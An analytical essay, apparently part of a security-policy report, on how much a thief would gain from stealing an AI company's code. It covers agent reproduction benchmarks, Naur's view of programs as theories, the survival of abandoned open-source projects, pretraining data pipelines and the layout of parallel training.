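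Agents had nearly solved the task by June 2026. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected faulty tasks and removed shortcuts from the benchmark. They found that Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in the revised version and that four other agents each solved 97.4%. Better models explain part of the rise, but the harness also made a large difference. GPT-5.4 solved 51.3% of the tasks in the benchmark's original harness and 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex CLI.

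| | PaperBench | CORE-Bench, hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Material supplied | Paper and authors' clarifications | Code, data and instructions |
| Task | Write the code and repeat the experiments | Run the code and report particular results |
| Marking | Partial credit | Every question about a paper must be right |
| Human performance | 41.4% on three papers in 48 hours | Researchers had already run every program |
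| Best score in the first test | 21.0% | 21% |
| Later score | 24.4% (o1, 2025) | 100% on the corrected version (2026) |

Subtracting one column from the other does not give a controlled comparison, because the papers, the amount of work and the marking all differ. It is a coincidence that the first score in each column is 21%. The PaperBench scores also come from models that are several generations old, and current models would very likely do much better.

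The choice of papers biases the comparison too. Siegel and colleagues included only programs that they could run themselves within 45 minutes using a fairly simple command. As *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out, this favours projects that are already reproducible. Agents that score 100% on these projects might do much worse on the code that Collberg's team couldn't get to work.

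Nadgir and colleagues asked five researchers to reproduce one result from each of 20 machine learning and social science papers, with or without an AI agent. They did not require the papers to be reproducible. Sessions without an agent lasted 2.11 times as long as those with one. Five of the 25 sessions without an agent hit the three-hour limit, while none of the 25 with an agent did. In 19 of the assisted sessions, the agent worked on its own once a person had started it. But nobody had verified in advance what the code should produce, so the study measures speed better than correctness.

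### Taking code away from the same papers

Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) came closer to a controlled test in *From Reproduction to Replication*. They chose four papers whose code worked and which other researchers had already replicated, then deleted functions (self-contained pieces of a program) averaging 26 lines each. The agent was given the remaining code and the paper without its numerical results. It had to write the missing functions, run the experiments and get within 5% of the true results.

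Kim and colleagues checked that the complete original code produces the right results. With one function missing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 36.5% of the time, and with two missing, 9.6%. With five missing, most models' success rates were close to zero.

Having to write two functions instead of one explains much of the drop from 36.5% to 9.6%. If an agent had a 36.5% chance of getting each function right, and the two were independent, it would get both right 13% of the time, only a little more often than the observed 9.6%.

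Kim and colleagues also tested agents without the paper. When one function was missing, GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the 85 tasks with the paper and 34.1% without it, a difference of one task. The agents could often infer what the missing function did from the code around it. The paper became more useful as more functions were removed, and with four missing, agents without the paper failed every time. A thief with a nearly complete codebase might therefore fill a small gap without documentation, but someone with scattered fragments would need the documentation too.

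These findings may not generalize, because the study used four well-documented papers, models from 2024 and early 2025, and a budget of 30 minutes and one dollar per attempt. Most of each codebase was always present, so the study did not test reproduction from the paper alone.

Nadgir and colleagues analysed logs that allow a second comparison, with newer models. When a paper's own program failed, agents that found and fixed the cause reached the right answer in 95.2% of runs. Agents that abandoned the program and wrote their own reached it in 67.8%. On 26 papers where agents had tried both approaches, the rates were 96% and 68%.

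When trying to reproduce a paper about drug sensitivity, Claude Opus 4.5 could not install a library, so it rewrote the analysis with different data preparation and got the wrong result. The same model in another harness patched the original program and got the correct result.

Agents may have rewritten programs mainly when repair was hard, which would exaggerate the gap. But they could still read the original code while rewriting it, and someone with only the paper could not, which would make the gap too small. I would treat the 28-point gap as a rough indication that keeping the original code helps, not as an estimate of how much.

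### Reproducing a result and improving on it

Released code seems to help most when a program is long, when the paper leaves out many settings, and when the aim is to reproduce the same result on similar machines. It helps less when a method is short and clearly described, since Raff rebuilt 80% of the programs of up to 500 lines without it. The failures that Gundersen and colleagues traced to datasets suggest that code cannot replace missing data.

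Most of these tests also require less understanding than a developer needs to build something better. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, took 41% of its CORE-Bench answers directly from the text output of unmodified programs. An agent can do that without knowing why the method works or whether the program does what the paper describes.

Rewriting a program is slower than running existing code, but it can teach the person who does it things that a thief who only runs stolen code would not learn. Raff says he has always understood a method best once he could implement it, and that more than once his own version gave better results than the original paper.

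Someone trying to improve a system has no published answer to check against. Nadgir and colleagues asked agents after each run how confident they were. The agents were right 93% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 32%, and it predicted which answers were wrong no better than chance. That does little harm when the correct number is already in a paper, but in a new experiment somebody has to judge whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug.

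## Why a program loses value without its authors

The people who wrote a program are usually the best at judging whether a surprising result comes from a bug, and Peter Naur thought they could never fully pass on this ability in writing. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build as they work, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. If he was right, a thief who copies every file still lacks the programmers' understanding, which is the most valuable part.

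### What Naur meant by a theory

Naur called this understanding a theory, a word he borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. To have Newton's theory of mechanics, for example, a person must know that force equals mass times acceleration, but must also see that the law applies to pendulums and planets, and recognise new cases when they come up. Naur thought nobody could reduce this recognition to rules, just as nobody can state the criteria by which they recognise a face or a tune.

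A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain which part of the world each piece of the program deals with, and what it leaves out. She can also explain why each piece is the way it is. When somebody wants the program to do something new, she can see which existing feature the request resembles, and so where the change belongs. Naur thought documents fall short on all three. For example, a design document may give a reason for a choice, but somebody still had to judge that the reason applied.

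His main example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a particular computer. Group A had written a good one. Group B wanted to extend the programming language slightly and compile it for a different computer, so it signed a contract for A's annotated code, a lot of written design discussion, and personal advice. When A reviewed B's draft additions, it found several major cases where B had overlooked facilities that the compiler already had and the documentation discussed at length. B had instead proposed patches that would have ruined the design's simplicity. Members of A saw this instantly and suggested simple alternatives.

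With this help, Group B finished its compiler. Other programmers in B's organisation later took it over without Group A's guidance. About ten years later, a member of Group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that additions had made it useless.

Naur's other case is an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. The programmers who installed it and found its faults had worked on it since its design. They relied on memory and the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help. The programmers who ran particular installations had the documentation and full guidance, but regularly got stuck on problems that the first group solved easily.

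Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program can still run and give useful results, so people notice its death only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. New programmers can learn the theory by working closely with people who have it, but Naur considered it "strictly impossible" to re-establish it from documentation alone. He advised a new team to throw the old code away and solve the problem from scratch, which he expected to cost no more than reviving the old program, and possibly less.

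### What this predicts for a thief

By this definition a stolen codebase is already dead, because none of its authors work for the thief. The thief should still find it easy to copy and run the code, and with similar chips and data could use a stolen training framework to repeat the company's training runs. The difficulty should start when the thief has to debug the framework or make substantial changes to it, such as finding out why a run has become unstable, moving the framework to other chips, or adding a new model design.

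The thief might not notice the damage for some time. Naur pointed out that programmers can usually make a given change in many correct ways, some of which fit the design while others are clumsy patches. A clumsy patch may work perfectly well at first, but it makes later changes harder. That might never affect a thief who wants to train one model, but it probably would affect one who hopes to keep up with the original company for years.

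A capable team can gain more from stolen code than the ability to run it, though Naur's advice to start again seems to imply there is little else to gain. Naur himself wrote that programmers build better theories when they know model solutions to typical problems, and a competitor's working code is a model solution. A team that writes its own version can also keep the stolen program running and compare the two programs' outputs at each step.

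Naur's evidence is also thin. Both cases come from his own experience or that of people directly involved. He does not estimate how long Group B would have taken without A's code, which someone valuing a theft would want to know. He offers no controlled experiments, though he criticises advocates of programming methods for the same omission.

### Open-source projects that lost their main developers

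Open-source software provides a larger test, because anyone can see who changed the code and when they stopped. Researchers use the truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would put a project in serious trouble. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) estimated it for 1,932 popular projects. A program identified each file's main authors from who had created it and who had changed it most, then looked for the smallest group who were main authors of at least half the files. In 57% of the projects, that group was one person.

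The original study counted a developer as gone if her last change came at least a year before the project's latest one. It counted a project as surviving if it lost all its main developers and somebody new later became one. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study on a much larger set of less popular projects.

| | Avelino and colleagues | Nourry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
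| Projects studied | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| Lost all main developers at least once | 315 (16%) | 32,689 (90%) |
| Survived, as a share of those | 128 (41%) | 8,849 (27%) |
| Recoveries that depended on one new main developer | 86% | 96% |
| Age of survivors when they lost their developers | Younger than the others | Older than the others |

Popularity may explain much of the gap between 16% and 90%, but the studies also used different rules. Avelino and colleagues excluded projects whose owners had labelled them unmaintained. They also compared each developer's last change with the project's latest change, so a project where everybody stopped at once would not count as a loss.

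In both studies most projects did not recover, which fits Naur's prediction. But some recoveries are hard to reconcile with a strict version of it. In 41% of Avelino and colleagues' surviving projects, all the new main developers had made their first change after the old ones left. People with no earlier recorded work on the code therefore rescued about one in six of the projects that had lost their main developers.

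Avelino and colleagues also surveyed the new main developers and received 33 replies. Just over half of those who explained their motives were already using the software. Asked about obstacles, 7 of 27 mentioned lack of time and 5 mentioned difficulty getting permission to change the main copy. Only 3 mentioned lack of experience, and the listed barriers did not include difficulty understanding the code. However, the survey reached only people who had succeeded, so it missed anyone who gave up because they couldn't understand the code.

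A thief would have his own copy and could pay engineers for their time, so the two most common obstacles would matter less. But he couldn't contact the program's authors, so he would lack the most common source of help. Of the 29 developers who said what had helped them, 12 named friendly and active owners or members of the project, which is close to what Naur recommended.

The failures are harder to interpret, because volunteers may leave a program alone for lack of interest. *MALTA* (2026) cites a survey in which developers most often archived a project because an alternative had replaced it or because it had evolved into a successor. In the projects that Avelino and colleagues counted as failures, minor contributors still made a median of 126 changes after the main developers left. People could evidently change these programs without taking charge of them, although the count doesn't measure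 the quality of the changes.

The truck factor also does not count people who understand code they did not write. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) cites studies at Google and Microsoft in which reviewing colleagues' changes doubled the number of files that developers knew. Some projects that survived losing their main developers may therefore have kept reviewers who understood part of the code, and a thief would start with less understanding than those projects had.

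Evidence from scientific software also hints that understanding matters. Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026), in *Beyond the Grave*, studied 750 scientific projects that had gone quiet and then become active again. A new contributor had taken over 48 of them. Of those 48, 58% recovered and then declined, and only 21% made a lasting recovery, compared with about 31% of projects that had repeatedly stopped and restarted. The researchers suggest that knowledge of the scientific field may not transfer with the files. But they found no significant link between what triggered a revival, such as a new contributor or the original maintainer's return, and how long the recovery lasted.

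None of these studies covers a private company's training code, and Avelino and colleagues warn against generalising to closed-source projects. The studies do make it likely that strangers can sometimes take over a program, but they don't show how much of the usual failure comes from missing knowledge.

### What tests, documents and change histories preserve

One objection to Naur is that companies write down much more than the program. Tests record the correct behaviour in particular cases, so someone new to the code who breaks something may find out within minutes. Design documents explain why the engineers chose one structure over another. Change histories link each line to a date, an author and a short explanation called a commit message.

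Explaining a choice in the code can save a lot of work later. An engineer who wanted to change the unusual optimiser constant in OpenAI's PPO program would have most of the information she needed if somebody had noted in a commit message that the usual default made early runs unstable.

This reply works best against Naur's second point, that only programmers can explain why each part is as it is. They can often state the reason in a sentence, which makes it relational knowledge in Collins's sense. Naur also allowed that a new team might construct a different theory from the original, which he saw as a danger because it might not match the code. But a thief doesn't need the original theory if his own is good enough to make the next change.

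The reply is weaker when the record exists but the reader does not see that it applies. Group B had the relevant pages and still proposed the wrong additions. More pages would not obviously have helped, but a few minutes with a member of Group A did. Tests have a related weakness, since they cover only the faults somebody expected. The end-of-text fault that Huang and colleagues described produces no error message, so a test would catch it only if the test's author already knew about it.

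Project records also tend to be patchy. Student analysts working with Malviya Thakur and colleagues read commit messages, discussions and project descriptions to find out why work on 649 scientific projects had paused. They could not tell for 341 of them, or 52.5%. The figure falls to 42.2% without the 14 analysts who most often found the evidence insufficient. Many such projects have a single maintainer who writes brief messages, and a large company's records are probably fuller. The analysts were also looking for the reasons for pauses rather than for lines of code, so their results are only indirect evidence about what a stolen project history would explain.

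*Learning From Software Failures* (2025), a case study of a national space research centre, suggests that even professional teams have trouble keeping and finding knowledge of past failures. Six of ten interviewees said that people often joined and left, taking this knowledge with them. One had saved a lot of time by reading colleagues' notes on earlier problems, but others could not find what they needed in the internal wiki unless somebody sent them the link. A thief who copied that wiki would have no colleague to point out the right page, although AI tools that search and explain unfamiliar material may reduce this disadvantage.

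### Records of failed experiments

Failed experiments may be the most valuable part of a company's written records, because competitors can rarely learn about them anywhere else. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that groups waste effort on methods that others have already tried, because papers leave out most failures. Experienced researchers remember many such failures, and *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) describes this memory as the tacit knowledge behind their sense of which ideas are promising. An experiment log records some of that knowledge in a form that others can copy.

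In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) analysed 24,008 attempts by AI agents at RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. Failed attempts accounted for 90.2% of the total dollar cost and 59.2% of the tokens. A record that prevented all of these failures would have cut the dollar cost by about 90%, and one that prevented half of the failed spending would have cut it by 45%.

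A thief should not expect savings on that scale. The agents attempted the same few tasks repeatedly, and many failures probably came from models too weak to succeed even with good notes. A company's research also covers questions that a thief may not care about.

Liu, Pei and colleagues also tested what better records add when agents already have a paper and its code. They designed a package that separates the reasoning, code, results and abandoned attempts. With it, agents answered 93.7% of questions about the research correctly, up from 72.4%. Their success rate at reproducing the work rose much less, from 57.4% to 64.4%. Agents could evidently answer questions about research that they could not reproduce, as Naur would have expected. The package could also include information from logs and marking rubrics, so the improvement may not come only from the record of failures.

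On five open-ended tasks in which agents tried to improve on earlier results, notes on past failures sped up progress but could also keep a capable agent too close to what others had already tried. A strong competitor with a stolen log might likewise reject an idea that it would otherwise have made work.

How much people can learn from a failure depends on what somebody wrote down about it. An ordinary training log may contain only the settings and a curve that goes wrong. The package has a place for the idea behind each failed attempt, how it failed and what the researchers learned. *XScientist* (2026) describes a similar format that also keeps bugs and later repairs, because a successor who sees only the final success cannot tell whether somebody changed the measure of success midway or quietly dropped an inconvenient comparison.

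Suppose a company tried a new reinforcement learning method and training collapsed because of a mismatch between its inference and training engines. The log might make the method look bad even though the software was at fault. An engineer who was there might remember that the team later fixed the engines and never tried the method again. A thief with the log would know the run had failed, but would have to repeat it to find out whether the method was any good.

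## Pretraining data pipelines

A data pipeline preserves the results of experiments more reliably than a log does, because the chosen setting usually ends up as a number in the code. If a team tries five cut-offs for a filter and keeps the best one, anyone who copies the pipeline gets that cut-off but not the other four.

Most published pipelines start from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots begun in 2007. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also run their own crawlers, but much of the raw material is public, and developers differ mainly in how they process it. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues wrote in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) that developers often treat their methods as "closely guarded trade secrets". Their employer, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, published a 15-trillion-token dataset and the code that made it, and other groups have since done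 the same. These open pipelines are the best available guide to what closed ones contain.

### Extracting text and applying rules

The first step is to separate a page's text from its menus, adverts and formatting, and choosing a program to do this takes judgement. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared several programs using a benchmark that fixes the model, the training recipe and the computing power, so that only the data changes. Their main score, CORE, combines 22 tasks on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Training on text that Common Crawl had already extracted gave a score of 20.7, compared with 24.5 for text extracted with trafilatura and 24.1 with resiliparse. They chose resiliparse because it runs eight times as fast as trafilatura.

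In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA chose jusText instead of trafilatura because they wanted as much good text as possible. From 13 snapshots, jusText yielded 104 billion high-quality tokens, compared with 80 billion for trafilatura.

Next, a small classifier estimates whether a page is in English. FineWeb keeps pages that score at least 0.65, while Nemotron-CC's threshold is 0.3. Rules then remove pages that look like junk. To design theirs, Penedo and colleagues computed more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse dataset, looked for values that were much commoner in the worse one, and arrived at 16 candidate rules. They trained models to test the candidates and kept three:

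| FineWeb removes a page if | Share of tokens removed |
|---|---|
| At most 12% of its lines end in punctuation | 10.14% |
| At least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines | 12.47% |
| At least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters | 3.73% |

Together the rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

Filtering rules also discard good text. Su and colleagues found that a standard set removed 18% of the tokens that a quality classifier had rated highly, so they applied the rules only to lower-rated pages.

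### Removing duplicates

The web contains many copies of the same text, and most pipelines find near-copies with a method called MinHash. The program breaks each document into overlapping five-word sequences, applies a hash function that turns every sequence into a number, and records the smallest. The chance that two documents share this smallest number equals their similarity s, the fraction of their distinct sequences that they have in common. FineWeb repeats this with 112 hash functions in 14 groups of 8, and treats two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers in any group match. The probability of that is

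P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The numbers 14 and 8 determine how similar two pages must be before one is removed. With these values, a pair that is 75% similar has a 77% chance of matching, and a pair that is 50% similar has a 5% chance.

Such a setting is easily misreported in prose. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which covers an earlier dataset, describes 9,000 hashes "divided into 20 buckets of 450 hashes". Taken literally, this would catch a pair that is 98% similar only about 0.2% of the time, which hardly fits the stated aim of finding licences that differ only in a few names. With 450 buckets of 20 hashes, the chance of catching a 75% similar pair is 76%, almost the same as FineWeb's. The report probably swaps the two numbers, and anyone with the code could check in seconds.

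Developers also have to decide which documents to compare when removing duplicates. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, which cut 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion but hardly improved the resulting models. In one snapshot from 2013, the text they had kept trained a worse model than the text they had removed. Good pages tend to reappear in later snapshots, so deduplication had removed them from the old one and left behind adverts and keyword lists. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and worked better.

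Later pipelines changed this approach. Su and colleagues point out that the educational subset of FineWeb and the DataComp-LM dataset are each about 80% near-duplicates, a drawback in long training runs because repeating text helps less after about four passes. They removed duplicates globally. *FineWeb2* (2025), which covers other languages, did the same, then used the number of copies to decide what to repeat. *GneissWeb* (2025) kept FineWeb's documents but cut repeated passages, which raised the scores of a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The best deduplication setting seems to depend on how long the model will train, so a thief with a different training budget could copy the wrong one.

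### Quality classifiers and rewritten text

For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings, ran it over all of FineWeb and kept pages that scored at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. In a test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the filtering raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, a set of science questions, from 46% to 57%.

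The main judgement here is in a prompt. Penedo and colleagues told Llama to focus on school-level knowledge, because it might otherwise have favoured highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

Li and colleagues used a simpler classifier that learns to tell good examples from random web pages. When the good examples were answers written for instruction-following models and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, the CORE score was 41.0, compared with 35.7 for Wikipedia. Keeping the top 10% of pages instead of the top 20% added another 2.3 points. Few people would have guessed that a Reddit forum would help more than an encyclopaedia. Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in choosing training data, so a record of tests may be more useful here than an experienced engineer's judgement of text.

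Nemotron-CC combines three classifiers and takes the highest score, because each earlier classifier missed most of the good text. A 12-billion-parameter model then rewrites some pages. It rewrites poor pages in the style of Wikipedia, and turns good pages into question-and-answer pairs, summaries and lists as well. The rewriting produced 1.9 trillion of the dataset's 6.3 trillion tokens. The code sets the prompts. It also sets the length of each passage, because the model left out detail when given long ones.

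Ettinger and colleagues later tested these rewritten texts for Olmo 3. The question-and-answer pairs helped, but four other kinds did worse than ordinary text, so the team left those four out. Someone who had copied NVIDIA's prompts without running this test might have used a lot of computing power to generate text of little use, at least for the late training stage in which the Olmo team tried it.

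### Choosing the mixture and the order

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. To decide how much of each topic to use, they trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures, about five per category of data. They fitted a formula that predicts each test score from the mixture, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average, subject to a limit on repetition. The chosen mixture contained far more science, mathematics and software than the web does. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, scores fell on 13 of 54 tasks and improved or stayed level on the rest.

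Within a topic, the program repeats the best pages up to seven times and drops the worst. A thief would find these proportions in a configuration file, but they are right only for the Olmo team's documents. When the team added new sources, it had to rerun part of the search for proportions.

The order of the data also matters, because developers save their best material for the end. To choose that material, the Olmo team took a partly trained model and trained it further on 5 billion tokens from a candidate source and 5 billion from the web. They ran 80 such tests, considered 25 sources of mathematics and kept five. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-trillion-token mixture split into three phases of 13, 4 and 3 trillion tokens.

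### Olmo 3 from crawl to training set

Ettinger and colleagues published enough counts to follow the web pages through the whole pipeline.

| Step | Documents left | Removed at this step | Removed, as a share of the original crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from 104 crawls | 252.6 billion | | |
| Blocklist, rules and English filter | 38.8 billion | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Exact copies | 12.8 billion | 67% | 10.3% |
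| Near-copies | 9.8 billion | 23% | 1.2% |
| Repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 1% (but 14% of the text) | Under 0.1% |
| Selection by topic and quality | 3.15 billion | 67% | 2.6% |

About one document in 80 survived. The 9.7 billion documents left after deduplication held 8.14 trillion tokens, and the final selection supplied 4.51 trillion, counting repeats. The team added 805 billion tokens from academic PDFs, 409 billion of code, and about 205 billion from mathematical web pages, papers and encyclopaedias, bringing the total to 5.93 trillion. The code came from a pool of 137 billion tokens, so each file appeared in the training data about three times on average.

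The 84.6% published for the first step combines the effects of the rules and the language filter. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied similar filters one at a time to a 670-million-token sample of the crawl. The English filter alone kept 28.2% of the tokens, a rule against repetition kept 45.3%, and a rule requiring common English words kept 50.4%. A full set of rules kept 13%. Much of the 84.6% was therefore probably text in other languages, which takes no secret knowledge to remove.

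### What the experiments cost and gained

Developers choose most of these settings by ablation, an experiment that changes one ingredient and measures the effect. Penedo and colleagues trained over 70 models, two for each version of the data, which took about 80,000 hours on H100 chips. At $2 an hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues use for their own training, the computing would cost about $160,000. That excludes researchers' salaries, but it is small compared with the $2.75 million that Ettinger and colleagues estimate for training their largest model.

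Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments at five scales, ranging from 26 to 7,300 H100 hours per model. They compared ten ways of preparing data and found that results for models with about 400 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with results at 7 billion. At 1.4 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.96. A group with modest resources can therefore learn much of what a richer group can about how to prepare data.

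The gains at fixed compute are large. Su and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each and changed only the web portion, which made up 73% of the data.

| Web data | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 42.9 | 53.2 |
| DataComp-LM | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC, full | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, best part | 59.0 | 60.1 |

These are all carefully filtered public datasets from the same year, yet the gap between the best and the worst on MMLU is 16 points. The average varies much less, partly because classifiers that favour educational text help most with exam questions.

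Filtering may matter less to developers with a great deal of computing power. Mohri and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on the 670-million-token sample and on five filtered versions of it, with many passes over the data. Filtering helped small models, but large models that trained for long enough did best on the unfiltered text, apparently because they could learn something even from poor pages. The team repeated part of the comparison with larger samples and models and projected that, for the full 240-trillion-token crawl, training on unfiltered text might beat training on text filtered by a standard set of rules once training compute reaches about 10³⁰ operations.

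That is about a million times the compute of Olmo's largest model, so the finding does not make filters useless today, but it suggests that the best threshold loosens as compute grows. A thief with a small cluster could therefore train a worse model by copying the filter settings of a company with a very large one.

### What each part would give a thief

| Part stolen | What it provides | What is still missing | Public substitute |
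|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline code | Thresholds, prompts and the order of steps | Raw pages, computing time, reasons for the settings | Good: Hugging Face, NVIDIA and the Allen Institute have released theirs |
| Trained classifiers | The ability to score new pages immediately | Evidence that the scores suit the thief's own model | Good for English educational text |
| Ablation results | Which alternatives lost, and by how much | Assurance that the ranking holds at another scale | Partial: most published tests use models of 8 billion parameters or fewer |
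| Finished dataset | Text that is ready for training | A way to extend or update it | Good for web text, poor for private sources |

The finished dataset saves the most work but is the hardest to copy. Olmo's deduplicated web text takes up 36.5 terabytes uncompressed, while the 32-billion-parameter model takes up about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A classifier or a configuration file is far smaller, and someone with the usual public crawl could use either to rebuild much of the dataset. Running the FineWeb-Edu classifier over 15 trillion tokens took only 6,000 H100 hours.

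The Olmo team's experience suggests that a published method can sometimes replace a dataset, though not always as efficiently. The team wanted to use SwallowMath, a collection of rewritten mathematical web pages, but its licence was too restrictive. They ran the same prompt with a different language model, and the resulting dataset raised the score on a mathematics benchmark by 18.5 points, compared with 16.0 for the original. Their version was also larger, which may explain the difference. When they did the same for a collection of Python code, their version raised the score on a programming test by 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the original, and overtook the original only when they trained on more of it.

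Many developers no longer need to rebuild a pretraining data pipeline, because they can use public datasets. *OPEN-1B* (2026) combines four public sources and relies on their creators' filters, adding only three simple ones. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an 8.2-trillion-token dataset for a much larger model. Its English web pages and code come mainly from NVIDIA's open datasets, though the model's Korean developer, SK Telecom, built its own system for extracting text from Korean PDFs. For English web text, someone who stole a pipeline would gain little over SK Telecom, which obtained its data legally.

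### Have open pipelines caught up?

Training data is arguably the best-kept secret in AI development. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read its design from the files, but not the text that trained it. In 2024 Li and colleagues observed that the makers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma gave at most a coarse description of their training data, and that such details were becoming rarer. They also used a standard model design throughout, so their results show how much difference data alone can make. If two companies have similar designs and chips, better data could account for much of the difference between their models.

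However, models trained on open data now match some models whose data is secret. NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. It scored 70.3 on MMLU, against 65.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on the same number of tokens, but its average lead across ten tests was only half a point. Ettinger and colleagues compared their 32-billion-parameter base model, Olmo, with Qwen 2.5, a model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba. Olmo led on open-ended questions (79.8 to 68.5) but trailed in mathematics (61.9 to 64.7), programming (39.7 to 48.3) and multiple-choice science (74.5 to 82.2).

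Neither comparison is conclusive, because the models differ in more than their data and none is close to the frontier. The competing models also came from companies that release their weights, and companies that keep their weights private may have better data.

The disagreement is largely about whether small experiments find the settings that are best for very large models. If they do, as the correlations in DataComp-LM suggest, outsiders can rediscover most of what a company knows for a few hundred thousand dollars. But DataComp-LM's largest models had 7 billion parameters, and the results of Mohri and colleagues give a reason to expect that the best filters are different for much larger models. In that case, a company's ablations on very large models would be worth far more than the thresholds in its code, and few others could afford to repeat those ablations.

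The use of rewritten text may also be making some of the know-how private again. For Trinity Large, the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens, including about 6.5 trillion of rewritten web text and 800 billion of code. That is over four times as much generated text as Nemotron-CC contains. The general method is public, but the company can keep its prompts, its choice of pages to rewrite and its checks on the output in its own code. A competitor would struggle to work these out from the finished model alone.

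On balance, open work has caught up in preparing English web text, where a stolen pipeline would probably save a capable team months at most. The case for secrecy is stronger for large-scale ablations, rewriting methods, and text that is not on the public web. Pipeline code shows only the choices that the ablations led to and contains none of the private text, so a thief would have to look elsewhere in the company's systems for the full ablation results or the text.

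## Training frameworks and cluster orchestration

Engineers training a large model use a training framework and cluster orchestration software to make thousands of chips work as one machine. Raff suspected that the cluster papers he could not reproduce left out details about these systems. Meta published many such details in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes a 405-billion-parameter model trained on up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips. Developers have since built much larger clusters, but few have described a training run as fully.

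### Four ways to divide the work

A model with 405 billion parameters takes up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Training takes far more memory than the weights alone, because the chips also hold gradients (which indicate how to change each weight) and running averages of past gradients. A common estimate is 16 bytes per parameter, or about 6.5 terabytes in total, which would fill 81 H100s. The framework therefore has to split the model across chips, and it can combine several methods of doing this.

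Tensor parallelism splits the large matrices inside each layer across chips. Each chip multiplies its own part, and the chips combine their partial results several times per layer. This takes so much communication that engineers usually keep it inside one server, where the links are fastest. Meta, for example, split each layer across the eight chips of a server.

Pipeline parallelism divides a model's layers into successive groups, called stages, and gives each stage to different chips, which pass their results to the next stage. The chips exchange less data, but those in the last stages are idle at the start of each batch, and those in the first stages are idle at the end. Meta used 16 stages.

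Each copy of the model was split across 8 × 16 = 128 chips. Meta then used data parallelism, running 128 copies on different text and averaging their gradients before each update, for a total of 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 chips.

Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, so Meta did not need it for Llama 3. The framework puts different sub-networks, called experts, on different chips and sends each token to the experts it needs. If too many tokens go to the same expert, the other chips have to wait. DeepSeek trained its V3 model (2024) on 2,048 chips with 16 pipeline stages, experts spread over 64 chips and no tensor parallelism. For Kimi K2 (2025), a model with about a trillion parameters, the Chinese company Moonshot AI also used 16 stages but spread the experts over 16 chips.

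### Why engineers find the layout by trial

These choices affect one another. In the simplest pipeline schedule, with p stages and m portions of data, the share of time that chips spend idle is

(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

Meta processed about 16 million tokens per update, or 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens, so each of the 128 copies of the model got 16 sequences. With 16 stages, the chips would have been idle 15/31 of the time, or 48%. Meta reduced this by giving each chip several separate groups of layers, so that work reached every chip sooner. With four groups per chip, for example, the idle share would be 15/79, or 19%, but the chips would have to exchange more messages.

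Adding chips can make the pipeline harder to keep full, because each copy of the model gets fewer sequences. On Meta's full cluster, each copy got 16 sequences, and the chips ran at 41% of their theoretical peak speed. With half as many chips, each copy got 32 sequences, and the chips ran at 43%.

Using fewer stages would also cut the waiting, but each chip would hold more layers and might run out of memory. The framework can save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later, which takes extra time. Even ignoring such options, there are 120 ways to write 16,384 as a product of tensor-, pipeline- and data-parallel sizes. Memory limits and slow links between servers rule out many of them. The best of the rest depends on how fast the network and kernels run in practice, which formulas predict only roughly. Engineers therefore narrow the list with estimates and time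 short runs of the most promising layouts. Meta wrote tools that predicted the memory use and speed of different layouts.

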